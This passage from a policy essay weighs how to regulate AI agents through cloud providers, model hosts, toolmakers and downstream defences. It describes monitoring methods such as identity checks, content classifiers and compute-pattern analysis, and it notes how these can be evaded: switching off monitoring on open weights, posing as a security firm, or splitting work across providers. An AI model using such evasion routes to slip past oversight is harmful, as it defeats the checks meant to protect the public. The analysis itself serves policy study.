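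The critique is strongest for things that change while an agent is running. An agent may gain a permission, recruit another agent or keep a memory that affects its later decisions. Gardhouse and colleagues think regulators need ways to monitor agents continuously and intervene, rather than rely on occasional reviews. Goemans and colleagues discuss technical measures that could support this, including identifiers for individual agents, limits on what agents can access and standard ways for them to communicate.

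Someone still has to carry out continuous monitoring, so it doesn't avoid the choice of target. The laboratory and the start-up could each monitor products on their own servers, but a private user with open weights could switch the monitoring off.

### Cloud providers and other hosts

Cloud providers are an attractive target because many builders and users rent computers from them. Narayanan and Kapoor make a related proposal to require anyone who hosts a model, whether its weights are open or closed, to monitor and report misuse. They expect monitoring to work better than refusals because an analyst can look at hundreds of requests from one account, while the model often has to judge a single request. The analyst may also know that an attack has already happened. But investigating after an attack is too late to prevent the harm, which matters most when the harm is irreversible. When they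 wrote in 2024, there was also little reliable public evidence on how well such monitoring worked.

Goemans and colleagues describe three methods a cloud provider could use, none of them straightforward: verifying who its customers are, looking for dangerous content in their work, and watching for unusual patterns of computing. Critics say customer checks are incompatible with other rules, such as privacy rules. Content is easiest to inspect when the provider runs the model as a service, because it can keep and open only the logs that an accurate classifier has flagged. The provider can see much less when a customer rents bare machines and runs its own model. Inspecting that work without exposing private data might require advances in confidential computing, which keeps data hidden even from the owner of the machines that process it.

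Computing patterns would reveal less private information, but an attack may not stand out in them. A search for software flaws can use a great deal of inference, but so can a large company's customer service. Attacks may also become harder to distinguish from ordinary use as more customers run long tasks.

Combining the methods would reduce false alarms. Suppose a provider has 100,000 customers, ten of whom are planning attacks. A classifier that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would produce about 1,000 false alarms. The provider could then investigate only the flagged customers who also had an unusual surge in computing. If eight in ten attackers and 5% of other customers have such a surge, about seven attackers and 50 innocent customers would remain, few enough for investigators to examine by hand.

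This calculation assumes that false alarms from the classifier and surges in computing are unrelated, but often they wouldn't be. A security firm that tests its clients' networks would produce both for legitimate reasons. The provider would need to know that the customer was a security firm, so separating defenders from attackers would depend largely on the third method, checking identity. A criminal could also pose as a security firm, or spread the work over several providers that don't share information.

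Goemans and colleagues say that nobody has yet studied in depth whether cloud monitoring is commercially, technically and legally feasible. They also question whether it would be legal and affordable on the required scale. A narrower duty on firms that run models as a service looks more realistic, because those firms already process the requests. It would reach many people who use open weights on rented services, but not those who run a small model on a computer at home.

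### Toolmakers and defences elsewhere

None of the five targets reaches the maker of specialist software unless that maker also has another role. A legislature could add tools as a sixth target, for instance by requiring sellers of the most dangerous software to check their customers. This would help most when the tool supplies a capability that many models could use, because restricting any one model would then achieve little. The seller would know what its software does but might not know whether a person or an agent was using it.

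A rule restricting these tools would hinder security professionals, who used vulnerability scanners long before language models existed. Hospitals depend on these professionals to find weaknesses before criminals do. The rule would also have little effect on tools that are already public, including Incalmo.

Where actors are hardest to reach, it may be easier to protect what they attack. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this for phishing, where a good email scanner blocks a harmful link whether a person or a model wrote the message. Goemans and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to use a dangerous genetic sequence and may have to order the material from a supplier. The US government's AI Action Plan requires federally funded researchers to use suppliers with robust screening. A supplier that screens all its orders doesn't need to know which model, scaffold or tool a customer used,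 or whether the customer used AI at all. But everyone except AI developers pays for these defences. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that developers have a moral responsibility to bear some of the cost, although they know of no legal tool that would force developers to do so.
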